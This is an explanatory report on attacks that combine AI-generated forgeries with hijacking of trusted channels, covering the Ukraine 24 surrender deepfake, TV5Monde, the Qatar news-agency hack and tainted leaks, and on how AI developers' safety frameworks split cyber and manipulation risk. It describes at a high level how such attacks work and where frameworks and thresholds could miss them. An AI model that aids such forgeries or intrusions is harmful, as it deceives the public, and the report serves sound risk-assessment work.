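# Attacks that combine generative AI with cyber intrusion, and how risk assessments count them

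## What a combined attack is

A combined attack uses both synthetic media and a cyber intrusion to achieve a single goal. Synthetic media is text, audio, images or video made or altered with generative AI. In the best-known example, from March 2022, intruders placed a forged video on the website of the news channel Ukraine 24. The video appeared to show President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender.

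People who assess the dangers of AI usually rate forgeries and break-ins separately, asking how convincing a forged video is and how much damage a break-in does. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats from generative AI, reports for example that people correctly identify AI-generated images only 62% of the time. That figure doesn't account for where an image appears, such as on an anonymous account or in the evening news. When viewers see a forged video only because someone broke into a broadcaster, nobody may be counting the harm, in which case estimates of harm from AI misuse are too low. Alternatively, the break-in may do nearly all the damage and the AI add very little, in which case rating the two separately makes little difference to an assessment of AI.

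Risk assessments currently treat cyberattacks and AI-generated content separately. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (November 2026) lists cyberattacks and fraud under "Misuse and Criminal Risks" and synthetic and false content under "Information Integrity Risks". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also has separate sections for AI-generated content, influence and cyberattacks. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* notes that there is no end-to-end account of the risks, but the risks it would connect are harmful content, attacks on AI models and the misuse of AI agents, which do not include the hijacking of a television station.

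### The terms

Suppose that parents rely on a school's text-message service to learn about snow days. The service is a trusted channel, a route by which people expect genuine messages from a known source. Broadcasters, news agencies, official accounts and app notifications are trusted channels too. A pupil who gets into the service without permission and sends a message from it has carried out a channel intrusion. This is also a combined attack if the message contains synthetic media, such as an AI-made recording of the head teacher's voice, but not if the pupil just types "school closed today".

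Time to correction is the time between a false message appearing and its real or supposed source publicly denying it. In this example, it is how long the school takes to tell parents that it is open. An intrusion could lengthen that time, because the school would normally send its denial through the service it has just lost.

Combined attacks overlap with cyber-enabled influence operations, a category that security companies already use. Microsoft's *Iran surges cyber-enabled influence operations in support of Hamas* defines these as operations that combine offensive hacking with coordinated, manipulative messaging meant to change what an audience thinks or does. For example, a shopkeeper might break into a rival's account, post an insulting notice and get friends to spread it while posing as customers. The definition doesn't require AI, so counts of these operations can't be used as counts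 of combined attacks.

In risk assessment, a threat model describes who might cause harm, by what path, with what means and against whom. A household that locks its door against passing thieves but does nothing about a skilled locksmith is acting on one. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains how the forum's members, all large AI developers, build theirs. They start from severe outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure or heavy losses from data breaches, and write out the steps an attacker would have to take. Then they identify the steps that are hardest for the attacker and ask whether an AI model would make those easier. The choice of outcome matters because an analysis that ends when the intruder gets in, or when the data leaks, leaves out whatever the intruder broadcasts afterwards.

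Uplift is the increase in an attacker's success or in expected harm due to AI, compared with the same attacker without it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) counts any of these as uplift: a higher success rate, more attacks, or attacks on better-defended targets. Researchers can measure it through what the Frontier Model Forum calls uplift studies, controlled trials that compare people using an advanced model with people using other resources, such as internet search. For a combined attack, the right comparison is the same intrusion with a message made without generative AI. Comparing it with no attack at all would attribute the intrusion's entire effect to the AI.

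A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer's framework requires extra safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum finds that developers have settled on two main tests for cyber risk: whether a model can significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it can run an attack from start to finish by itself.

### Three arrangements

*Securing Election Infrastructure Against the Tactics of Foreign Malign Influence Operations* (2024), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, states that hostile governments use information operations and cyber intrusions "hand-in-hand". They can combine the two in more than one way, and where the harm occurs depends on how they do it.

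In a hijacked channel attack, an intruder takes over a source's channel and uses the source's credibility to pass off forged material to the public, or a large part of it. This also works at small scale. Microsoft found that an Iranian group it calls Cotton Sandstorm sent bulk emails in late 2023 and, in at least one case, used a compromised account to make them look more authentic.

The forgery can also come first, deceiving an employee in a way that enables an intrusion. In RSA Conference's *Navigating the Nexus Between Cyber Operations and Influence Operations* (2024), Danielle Deibler and Max Lesser call this an "influence-enabled" cyber operation, as distinct from "cyber-enabled" influence, and give photorealistic AI-generated media as an example of what might be used to deceive the target. Meier (2025), in *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces*, a study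 for the Swiss defence ministry's research arm, observes that influence operations and social engineering (tricking people into giving access) use much the same techniques, including credible fake accounts. Influence operations target a social group, while social engineering targets an individual. One person's mistake is enough to let an intruder in, and the damage is whatever the intruder then does. A cyber assessment would probably include that damage in its total, but might not attribute any of it to the forgery.

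Finally, an attacker can steal genuine material and mix forgeries into it. Citizen Lab's *Tainted Leaks* (2017) gave the practice its name. In October 2016, intruders stole emails from David Satter, a journalist and critic of the Kremlin. Satter gave the researchers the originals, an unusual advantage that let them check line by line what a pro-Russian group called CyberBerkut later published. Several documents showed no sign of tampering, but a report on an investigative project at the US-funded broadcaster Radio Liberty was heavily altered. Whoever altered it cut references to Radio Liberty and expanded a list of articles from 14 to 24, which made one station's reporting look like a secret scheme to pay Russian journalists. Russian state media then presented the altered report as proof of a CIA-backed plot.

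A tainted leak doesn't need a trusted channel, because the real documents make the fake one beside them more credible. It is also awkward to rebut, since the victim may have to publish the private original to prove the alteration. When CyberBerkut altered budget papers stolen from the Open Society Foundations, a grantmaker, the changes came to light because another site released unaltered copies of some of the same papers. Responding quickly can help. After documents from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign were leaked in 2017, the campaign announced almost at once that they included fakes, and Citizen Lab thinks this may have made reporters slower to report on the material. No one has shown that any of these cases involved generative AI, so they are forerunners that fall outside the definition of a combined attack.

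### How separate ratings could miss harm

The most intuitive worry is that the two harms reinforce each other. An interaction effect is the amount by which the effect of two factors together differs from the sum of their separate effects. The textbook example is smoking and asbestos, which together raise the risk of lung cancer by more than the sum of their separate increases, as the title of *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk* indicates. Forgeries and intrusions could interact in a similar way. Viewers have reason to doubt a startling video from an unknown account, and they may take a startling line of text on a broadcaster's website for a prank. If the video appears on the broadcaster's site, the site may make the video more credible, and the video may make a prank seem less likely. If so, an assessor could rate the forgery and the intrusion correctly,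 add the two ratings and still underestimate the harm of the combined attack.

Thresholds create a separate problem, even when the components do not reinforce each other. Toxicologists encountered it with chemical mixtures. In the experiment described in *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish to a Mixture*, researchers exposed fish to several estrogenic chemicals, each at a concentration too low to have an effect alone. Together the chemicals produced more than 50% of an effect, consistent with a theory that the components simply add up. *Synergistic Disruption of External Male Sex Organ Development* reports a related result for four hormone-blocking chemicals and concludes that testing one chemical at a time may underestimate the risk. Malformations did not rise appreciably at the lowest combined dose, however.

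The analogy with AI is loose, because there is no dose scale for forgeries, but the structure is the same. A model might make good fake video and give modest help with hacking without crossing any cyber threshold. There may be no threshold for fake media, because the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) identifies only three areas of emerging consensus: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyber threats and autonomous behaviour by AI systems. The Forum also acknowledges that frameworks generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, who are the ones CISA has in mind.

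Some cases fit no category. Deibler and Lesser give the example of Fronton, a network of hijacked devices that most analysts took for a tool to knock websites offline. It could also run large numbers of fake social media accounts. As of 2024, analysts could record the first use in STIX, the standard format security teams use to exchange information about attacks, but not the second. Deibler and Lesser were promoting an extension to fix this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly places phishing and other purely social-engineering attacks outside the scope of its cyber section, in a note to its table of threats, and includes them only for comparison. When there is no category for part of an incident, that part is likely to be missing from the statistics, however serious it was.

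Even people who want to merge the study of disinformation with cybersecurity can overlook attacks that combine the two. In *Disinformation 2.0 in the Age of AI*, Mazurczyk, Lee and Vlachos (2023) argued that disinformation should count as a cyber threat and complained that researchers develop and evaluate defences against it one by one. Their list of four ways attackers might use AI does not include breaking into a real news outlet. It covers writing more convincing falsehoods, altering existing content to evade detection, attacking the detectors and planning the spread.

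### The case that the intrusion does the work

In the school example, most parents who get "school closed today" from the usual number will keep their children at home, and a cloned voice would probably add little. The same may be true of messages from broadcasters and official accounts. When someone defaced Ukrainian government websites in January 2022, officials feared the start of a wider cyber campaign, according to an EUISS account that mentions no synthetic media.

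Even when a forgery helps an attack, making it may not require AI. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives examples of "cheap fakes" made with ordinary tools. Someone slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words. Someone else cut the "not" from a clip of Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi saying that his opponent would not win. If an intruder could get the same result with an edit like that, the uplift from AI is close to zero, even if the broadcast does terrible harm.

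*Generative Propaganda* (2025) also supports the sceptics, but for a different reason. It finds that social context is a key bottleneck on whether AI content resonates or reaches many people, in contrast to explanations, including Kapoor and Narayanan's, that stress quality, cost and distribution. In a combined attack, a hijacked channel can give a forgery an audience it would otherwise lack, which removes the obstacle if distribution is what holds forgeries back. But if the obstacle is whether people are disposed to accept the message, the channel helps only to the extent that trust in the source changes their minds.

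Combining methods can also make an attack slower and less effective. Microsoft judged that Iran's influence operations without hacking in the first days of the Israel–Hamas war seemed quicker and more effective than its later combined operations, partly because they did not have to wait for an intrusion. This is an analyst's impression of one campaign, and the war itself was changing. Two hazards together are also not always worse than one. *Impacts of compounding drought and heatwave events on child mental health* found that exposure to both had no larger effect than exposure to one. A combined attack could likewise do no more harm than a single one if news of the break-in led viewers to dismiss everything the intruder had shown them.

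The sceptics have a strong argument about uplift, but assessments could still undercount the harm. Even if the AI added nothing and the typed message would have caused the same panic, an assessor who rates the break-in only by stolen data and hours offline would leave out the panic, and the total would be too low.

### What would tell the two views apart

*Is There Evidence for Synergy Among Air Pollutants in Causing Health Effects?* says that researchers need evidence on pollutants' separate effects, as well as their combined effect, to show that a combination is worse than the sum of its parts. Applying this requirement to forged messages means comparing four situations.

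| | Message made without AI | Synthetic media |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary account | Cheap fakes on social media | Deepfakes on social media |
| Hijacked trusted channel | Hijackings without generative AI | Combined attacks |

If the harms reinforce each other, the increase from left to right should be bigger in the bottom row than in the top one. If the intrusion causes nearly all the harm, the increase in the bottom row should be small, and most of the difference should be between the rows. Real incidents alone will rarely settle this, because they are few and differ in audience, message and time to correction. Statistical tests for interaction also have low power, even in pollution research, where data are far more plentiful.

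The claims about thresholds and categories need no such comparison, because they can largely be checked against the texts of safety frameworks and the forms of incident databases. For the other claims, hijackings from before generative AI give a baseline for the effect of a plain lie sent through a trusted channel, and later incidents and fraud cases show what changed once forgers had better tools. Monitoring by platforms and security companies gives some evidence of how often attackers combine generative AI with intrusion. Experiments on belief can keep the message the same and vary the source, which no real incident does, while capability tests and uplift studies measure how much AI helps the attacker. Risk models have to combine these quantities, which makes explicit the choice between adding the harms and letting them interact.

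## Safety frameworks and rules: how AI risks are divided

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks, which list the severe risks they assess and the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily, but since January 2026 a Californian law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish one. In Europe, developers can sign a Code of Practice. The code's section on the most advanced models is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which gives developers one way to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act.

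None of the following frameworks from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic has a category for combined attacks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026, the newest version the company lists publicly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers the company's own priorities, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties in California and the EU. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July, is voluntary, and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers the company's legal duties.

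| | Thresholds for cyber | Thresholds for manipulation | Judgement of overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | One | One, exploratory | None stated |
| OpenAI, governance framework | Three tiers | None yet | None stated |
| Anthropic, scaling policy | None | None | Required |
| European Commission, Code | Each company must define them | Each company must define them | Required |

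The forged surrender video on Ukraine 24's website is a convenient test of how safety frameworks divide AI risks. Intruders repeating the attack today might use a current AI model only to make the video and break in by ordinary means, or they might use it for the break-in too.

### The forged message

In Google DeepMind's framework, a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations "over the course of interactions with the model", and this could reasonably result in additional severe harm. Someone who watches an AI-generated video on a news site doesn't interact with the model that made it. Taken literally, the threshold applies to persuasive chatbots, and a model could produce flawless deepfakes of heads of state without reaching it.

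Google DeepMind's precautions depend on whether a model reaches the threshold, so the threshold's narrower wording matters more than that of the wider category. The wider category covers models with "high manipulative capabilities" that people could misuse to cause large-scale harm, and a forged broadcast could plausibly belong there. Google DeepMind also calls the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

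The company's testing fits the narrow wording too. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described experiments in which researchers measure participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to a baseline without AI or to one of two AI conditions, called explicit and non-explicit steering. The researchers measure attitudes and behaviour afterwards. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can change the minds of the people it interacts with, but it can't show what happens when a forgery appears under a broadcaster's logo.

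The framework recommends how well developers should protect a model's weights (the files that make up the trained model) against theft. For manipulation, Google DeepMind argues against very costly protection, partly because the harm scenarios have "lower velocity" and partly because society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. This is reasonable for chatbots that shift opinion gradually, but less so for a forged order to surrender, which does most of its damage quickly or not at all. The obvious social defence, a public denial, is also harder to deliver when the intruder controls the channel. The company currently recommends the same security level for manipulation, cyber and weapons risks, so reclassifying forged broadcasts would not change the protection.

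The EU's definition fits better. The European Commission describes harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", whether the target is the public or a few people who make important decisions. This includes deception, persuasion and messages tailored to individuals. The Commission adds that the danger arises "particularly through multi-turn interactions" (conversations with several exchanges), but this wording does not exclude a video that people watch once. OpenAI's definition is similar but explicitly includes influence operations and election interference, and it would easily cover the Ukraine 24 forgery.

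OpenAI tracked this kind of risk more formally in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023. Persuasion was one of the framework's four risk categories and covered static content as well as conversations. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, when it revised the framework to track only risks that meet five criteria. One is that the harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Another is that the harm must be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not qualify and chose to address it through other work, including its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. The severity criterion would probably exclude both slow persuasion and a false order that soldiers might act on at once,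 but the criterion about speed is a weaker reason to exclude the false order.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers manipulation again, alongside cyber offence, loss of control of AI systems, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The EU Code requires every signatory to assess these four risks, so OpenAI probably restored manipulation because of the Code, not because it had changed its mind. Something similar may have happened at Anthropic. When it announced its compliance framework in December 2025, it listed cyber offence but not manipulation, and by July 2026 it was listing both. Either the framework had changed or the first description was incomplete.

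The Code's signatories discussed manipulation at a taskforce meeting in March 2026. According to *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a summary by the civil-society digital policy project CADE, participants considered how to define realistic scenarios, such as those involving chatbots, applications or "widely distributed AI-generated content". That last phrase could include a forged broadcast. The summary doesn't mention hijacked channels, but it is only a few paragraphs long, so someone may well have raised them.

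### The break-in

Cyber thresholds measure how much a model helps an attacker. If the intruders used AI only to make the video, and not to break into Ukraine 24's website, the attack would not affect the model's cyber rating, whatever the broadcast led to. Under Google DeepMind's wording, the manipulation threshold would not cover the attack either, because no viewer interacted with the model. Both thresholds would miss the attack even if the forgery and the break-in did not reinforce each other.

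If the model did help with the break-in, Google DeepMind's cyber threshold could cover the whole harm. A model reaches the threshold if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, and the wording does not limit that harm to stolen data or broken computers. A footnote defines "additional" as relative to a baseline without generative AI, so deaths that followed a forged order could count to the extent that the attackers needed AI to get in or to make the order believable. It is unclear whether the attack would be "high impact", which the framework does not define. Taking over one website is technically a minor intrusion, and an assessor thinking of blackouts and mass data theft might never consider it.

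OpenAI divides cyber offence into three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** the model offers no more than public resources do, or gives material help with known methods of attack.
- **Tier 2:** it gives small organisations a substantial boost, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.
- **Tier 3:** with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal.

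These tiers rise with how hard the target is to attack and how little human help the attacker needs. The harm from a hijacked channel depends much more on how many people trust it. A first-tier model might be enough to break into a small station with poor security, even if an entire region relies on that station for emergency news.

The EU Code has a similar limitation. The European Commission defines cyber offence as enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems", and hijacking a news site may be neither large-scale nor sophisticated. The harm would still count as manipulation, since that definition covers deception whether or not AI helped with the hacking. But the definition does not mention the channel used to spread the deception, so an assessor could follow it faithfully and rate the surrender video as though it had appeared on an anonymous account.

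### How much harm counts

Safety frameworks mainly address catastrophes, and many forged broadcasts may be too small to fall under them. OpenAI's governance framework covers severe harm, including risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. The word "including" means these figures are not a strict minimum. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold, and the company acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

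A hijacked broadcast would at least count as a single incident, unlike a months-long campaign of persuasion. More than 50 people could die if troops or civilians acted on a false order. Someone would then have to decide whether the model that made the video had "materially" contributed to the deaths, or whether a typed order sent through the same intrusion would have had the same result. A false report might also cause investors to lose billions on paper for ten minutes and then recover nearly all of it. OpenAI does not explain whether that would count as a loss under the financial threshold.

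Google DeepMind gives no figure for severe harm. Version 3.1 of its safety framework introduced a lower threshold, the tracked capability level, for harm that is significant but not severe. So far these levels cover weapons risks and misaligned AI systems, but not cyber or manipulation risks, though the company may add more. A lower manipulation threshold could cover a forged broadcast that caused a panic and a few deaths, if Google DeepMind also dropped the requirement that people interact with the model.

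The EU Code also limits its scope to systemic risks. The European Commission treats a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The 2022 case shows that forging a video of a president doesn't require a state-of-the-art general-purpose model, so a company could argue that its newest model adds nothing to the danger. The company would still have to assess manipulation, which the Code always requires, but it might leave forged broadcasts out of the scenarios it considers.

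This would be a defensible use of limited staff if other parts of the company dealt with smaller harms. Google DeepMind describes its framework as a complement to wider safety practices that address other risks, and Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. A forged broadcast that a framework leaves out may still break a company's rules, but the framework doesn't require anyone to estimate the harm before releasing the model.

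### Adding the risks together

Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches none of the thresholds is "deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk". The company reasons that such a model should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to serious harm. That follows if each route to serious harm involves only one risk category. But if a model falls a little short of the thresholds for both cyber and manipulation, the published process has no step for assessing what someone could do with both capabilities. Google DeepMind expects its assessments to involve abilities that cut across categories, such as reasoning and tool use, and it continues to look for new categories. Neither practice tests for combined harm, though either could lead to such a test.

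Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, with an analysis of each threat and an assessment of overall risk. The thresholds in its scaling policy concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. An overall assessment based on those threats would include neither forgery nor hacking, so it would miss attacks that combine the two. However, Anthropic treats the listed threats as a minimum and promises to explain how it chooses which threats to assess, so it could add others.

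The EU Code comes closest of these texts to requiring companies to consider combinations. The European Commission includes "compounding or cascading" in the Code's list of characteristics that can contribute to making a risk systemic, which means that "the risk can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions". A break-in that makes mass deception possible fits this description well. However, the list only helps companies identify risks and adds no separate duty. Signatories must also examine the sources of each risk, which the Code's glossary defines as factors that might give rise to it "alone or in combination with other factors". The potential sources cover nearly all the ingredients of a combined attack, including offensive cyber capabilities, the ability to deceive, the ability to process audio and video, and interactions with other AI systems.

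Once a company has identified a risk, the Code requires it to write "appropriate" scenarios for that risk and model how harm might occur. A set of manipulation scenarios that included only chatbots would be hard to defend as appropriate. But the Code requires scenarios "for each identified systemic risk", so a company could write a full set for cyber offence and another for manipulation without connecting them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares companies' practices with the Code and includes the scenario requirement among its criteria, so there is some outside scrutiny of whether companies write scenarios at all.

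The most useful provision, at the end of the process, requires signatories to decide whether each risk and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable, and to justify the method they use. The glossary does not define overall systemic risk. Judging it might mean assessing the risks together, including how they interact, or it might mean confirming that every risk on the list is acceptable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, repeats the requirement to analyse each risk and the overall risk. The August 2025 version also listed "cascade potential" among the characteristics companies should use to select additional risks, which would give a company a reason to select combined attacks as a risk in their own right.

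The Code probably requires companies to check whether their risks can combine, because an overall judgement would otherwise be difficult to justify. It does not clearly require them to estimate the harm from a combined attack. Under its own terms, however, the Code should be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, which favours the reading that companies must estimate this harm. In practice, much will depend on what the EU's AI Office, which receives the companies' reports, accepts.

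### Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

OpenAI has no manipulation tiers yet because it is still developing a way to assess the risk. It also believes that many forms of manipulation, including influence operations, are best addressed by measures such as monitoring after release rather than by testing models beforehand. This view has some merit for forged broadcasts, because the harm depends in large part on the broadcaster, the audience and the war, which a laboratory test can't easily reproduce. Monitoring might also catch a user who asks for a fake presidential address one day and for help with a broadcaster's servers the next, a pattern that two separate tests would miss.

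But a company can only monitor its own services. Anthropic reports that its Claude models produce text and synthetic speech, so anyone who misused Claude in a break-in would need another company's tool for the video, and neither company would see the whole operation. Neither would detect a forger who ran a downloadable model on a private computer. Monitoring also tends to produce evidence after the fact, so it is more useful against a long campaign than against a single broadcast.

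The EU Code appears to require more than this. For the four risks that every signatory must assess, the European Commission requires measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. Companies may use other criteria only for other risks. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office explained at a July 2026 meeting how analysing a model's use after release can support risk assessment. In CADE's summary, this analysis can "complement" evaluations before release, which is a weaker claim than OpenAI's.

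None of this establishes that OpenAI is breaking the Code, because its public document only summarizes a fuller framework. Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted version but may remove sensitive material from what they publish. OpenAI's fuller version may include provisional manipulation tiers. Similarly, Google DeepMind states that it has developed specific scenarios for each of its risk categories, but its framework does not set them out. One of them could involve a hijacked channel. When a public framework omits something, that is good evidence that the company has not promised it, but much weaker evidence that its staff have not considered it.

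The Code's rules on serious incidents might bring the two halves of an attack together afterwards, because signatories must report the chain of events that led to an incident, the resulting harm and their model's role. The European Commission gives them five days to report if their model helped cause a serious cybersecurity breach. If the model only made the video, it did not cause the breach, so the deadline is ten days for a death or 15 for serious harm to health or property. A broadcast that frightened a country for an evening without injuring anyone might not require a report.

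### Why companies keep the categories apart

Separate categories make it clear who is responsible for each risk, with one team handling cyber risks, for example, and another handling manipulation. A risk that belongs to two teams can easily end up being handled by neither. The EU Code requires companies to assign the management of systemic risks to particular executives, who can delegate parts of the job to managers responsible for specific research areas or products. But it does not require companies to divide the work by type of risk, so a company could make one manager responsible for combined attacks.

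Measurement is a more serious obstacle, because the Code requires tiers to be measurable and defined in terms of a model's capabilities. Hacking skill can be measured this way. A model reaches the cyber tier in METR's template, for example, if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A forged broadcast has no comparable measure, because the result depends on the station's security and the viewers' trust, which are not properties of the model. A vague threshold for combined attacks could be worse than two precise ones if it let a company argue indefinitely about whether its model had reached it.

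The two halves of an attack also call for different safeguards. Anthropic restricts the use of its models to find security flaws and lets security professionals apply for an exemption. Such vetting doesn't address forged video. For that, a company might refuse to imitate real politicians or put a hidden mark in what its model produces. Google DeepMind likewise tailors its safeguards to each risk. If both sets of safeguards work, someone attempting a combined attack has to get past both, even though separate teams designed them.

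This is a good argument for models that have crossed both thresholds. It is weaker for a model that has crossed neither, since the framework may then require no safeguards of either kind. It also doesn't help when the tools come from different companies. Google DeepMind may conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if other public models are equally capable and less well protected. Often that will be true, even for the combined risk, because an attacker who can get both tools elsewhere can combine them. But every company can then correctly report a small contribution while none estimates the total. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution to the overall danger is limited.

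Companies could keep their categories and still close much of the gap by adding one scenario. The team responsible for manipulation would assume that an attacker already controls a trusted channel and estimate how much more harm the model's forgery would do than a typed message. The team would need a rough idea of the harm the typed message would do by itself, but it wouldn't need a new threshold or any detail about how the attacker got in.

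## Incident reports from 2014 to 2021: hijacked channels without generative AI

Intruders published lies through hijacked channels for years before convincing fake video was easy to generate. Most of their forgeries were text, with an occasional doctored photograph. The harm these forgeries did is the baseline for judging what AI adds when attackers combine it with intrusion.

### A false election result in Ukraine

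In May 2014, intruders broke into the computers of Ukraine's Central Election Commission, which publishes the country's election results. They had prepared a false result for the 25 May presidential election that put Dmytro Yarosh, a far-right candidate, first with 37% of the vote and Petro Poroshenko, the real winner, second with 29%. These figures come from *Ukrainian parliamentary election interference (2014)*, a case entry by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre. The word "parliamentary" in the title is an error.

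Accounts differ on whether the public saw this result on the commission's website. Ukrainian officials maintained that the attempt had failed, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian hacking attempt fails, but fake election news airs*. The Christian Science Monitor, which investigated the attack that June, also reported that the fake was discovered before its release. But according to The Daily Signal's *How Russia's Cyberattacks Have Affected Ukraine*, the hackers posted the result on the website 12 minutes before polls closed. The first version is probably right because it comes from people closer to the event, although Ukrainian officials had an obvious reason to play down a successful break-in.

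The false result still reached television viewers. According to a statement from Ukraine's security service carried by Kyiv Post, a presenter on Channel One, a pro-Kremlin Russian station, announced that night that Yarosh was leading and pointed to a supposed web page of the commission. If the officials are right, that page had never appeared on the real site. Viewers who believed it were trusting Channel One, which nobody had hijacked. A mock-up made with ordinary software would have been just as convincing, so generative AI would have added almost nothing, and even the break-in may have added little.

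The security service blamed Russia without qualification, though it was not neutral. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian government-connected hacktivist group CyberBerkut breaches Ukraine's Election Commission* attributes the breach to CyberBerkut, the pro-Russian group that later released the tainted leaks. It also says Ukrainian officials found malware from APT28, a hacking group connected to Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU.

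The attack did not change the outcome, because officials counted paper ballots by hand. OPORA's *Presidential election. Final report 2014* (2014), by a Ukrainian network of election observers, concludes that the count was fair and that no violation could have altered the result. Political scientists told the Monitor that the false result, if nobody had caught it, would have stirred unrest in the Donetsk region and could have opened the way for Russian military action. Channel One's viewers did see the false result, so it still reached part of the audience that raised this concern. But armed conflict had already begun in Donetsk, and there is no good way to isolate the broadcast's effect on it.

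### TV5Monde and the false CyberCaliphate

On the evening of 8 April 2015, intruders took the French international network TV5Monde off the air and seized its websites and social media accounts. They called themselves the CyberCaliphate and claimed to belong to Islamic State. Al Arabiya's *French TV5Monde hit by pro ISIS hackers* (2015) reports that they used the network's Facebook page to post threats against French troops and what looked like the identity cards and CVs of soldiers' relatives. They also posted a black banner and the words "Je suIS IS", a play on "Je suis Charlie", the slogan of solidarity after the *Charlie Hebdo* massacre that January.

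DW's *French TV channel hit by hackers claiming 'IS' ties* reported that the network regained its accounts by 2 a.m., so the messages stayed up for a few hours. TV5Monde's director, Yves Bigot, told the AFP news agency that the blackout lasted three hours, while Computer Weekly's *Cyber attack aimed at destruction, says TV5Monde* gives ten. The two figures may measure different things, since the three-hour figure ends when broadcasts partially returned, and full service resumed only the next afternoon.

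The false identity lasted much longer than the messages. A banner and some slogans were enough to misdirect suspicion for about two months. Authorities first suspected terrorism, and in a question to the government published by the Assemblée nationale, a member of parliament blamed "extremists" and connected the attack with the January killings. In *Attaque informatique contre TV5 Monde* (2015), issued the day after the attack, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, called the attack a method of propaganda but stated that nobody could yet be certain of its origin. By June, a judicial source had told AFP that investigators were looking at APT28, according to SecurityWeek. The French government did not formally blame the GRU until April 2025, ten years after the attack, in the French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025).

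Most of the documented harm came from the sabotage. Early estimates put the cost at more than €15 million over four years, and Bigot believed that the attackers wanted to destroy the company. The effect of the messages is much harder to determine. They may have frightened soldiers' families, and they misled some officials for a while, but France already feared Islamic State, with reason. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of TV5 Monde* acknowledges that nobody has established why Russian intelligence would pose as jihadists. An assessment that counted only the blackout and the repairs would capture most of the measurable harm, which supports the sceptics' view that the damage comes from the intrusion.

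### The emir's invented remarks

Of these incidents, the false message in the 2017 Gulf crisis seems to have done the most damage, but its effect is also the hardest to establish.

In the early hours of 24 May, intruders posted invented quotations from Qatar's emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, on the website and Twitter feed of the state news agency, QNA. In the posts, which were all typed text, the emir supposedly told a military graduation ceremony that he disapproved of the hostile talk about Iran during Donald Trump's visit to Saudi Arabia days earlier. He also supposedly called Iran an "Islamic power" and mentioned tensions with the Trump administration.

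Qatar denied the remarks the same day, and did so immediately according to its Government Communications Office in *Qatar marks one year since QNA hack* (2018). Media in some neighbouring states kept carrying the remarks despite the denial, as Reuters (2017) noted that day. The National (2017), a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), wrote that Qatar was "claiming" a hack. Gulf governments also rejected Qatar's explanation, and by early June their local media had launched "a barrage of attacks on the emir", according to Reuters' *FBI helping Qatar probe alleged agency website hacking* (2017). On 5 June, twelve days after the hack, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt cut diplomatic and trade ties with Qatar.

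The culprit is in dispute. US investigators at first suspected Russian hackers, according to a CNN report quoted by Snopes (2017). In July the Washington Post cited unnamed US intelligence officials who blamed the UAE. According to Firstpost, they said senior Emirati officials had discussed the plan on 23 May, the day before the false story appeared. The UAE replied that it "had no role whatsoever". International Business Times UK's *Who was behind the Qatar hack?* adds that the US officials were unsure whether the UAE had carried out the attack itself or paid someone else, and that their evidence was not public. The UAE remains the leading suspect, but the case against it is uncertain because it relies on anonymous officials and unpublished evidence.

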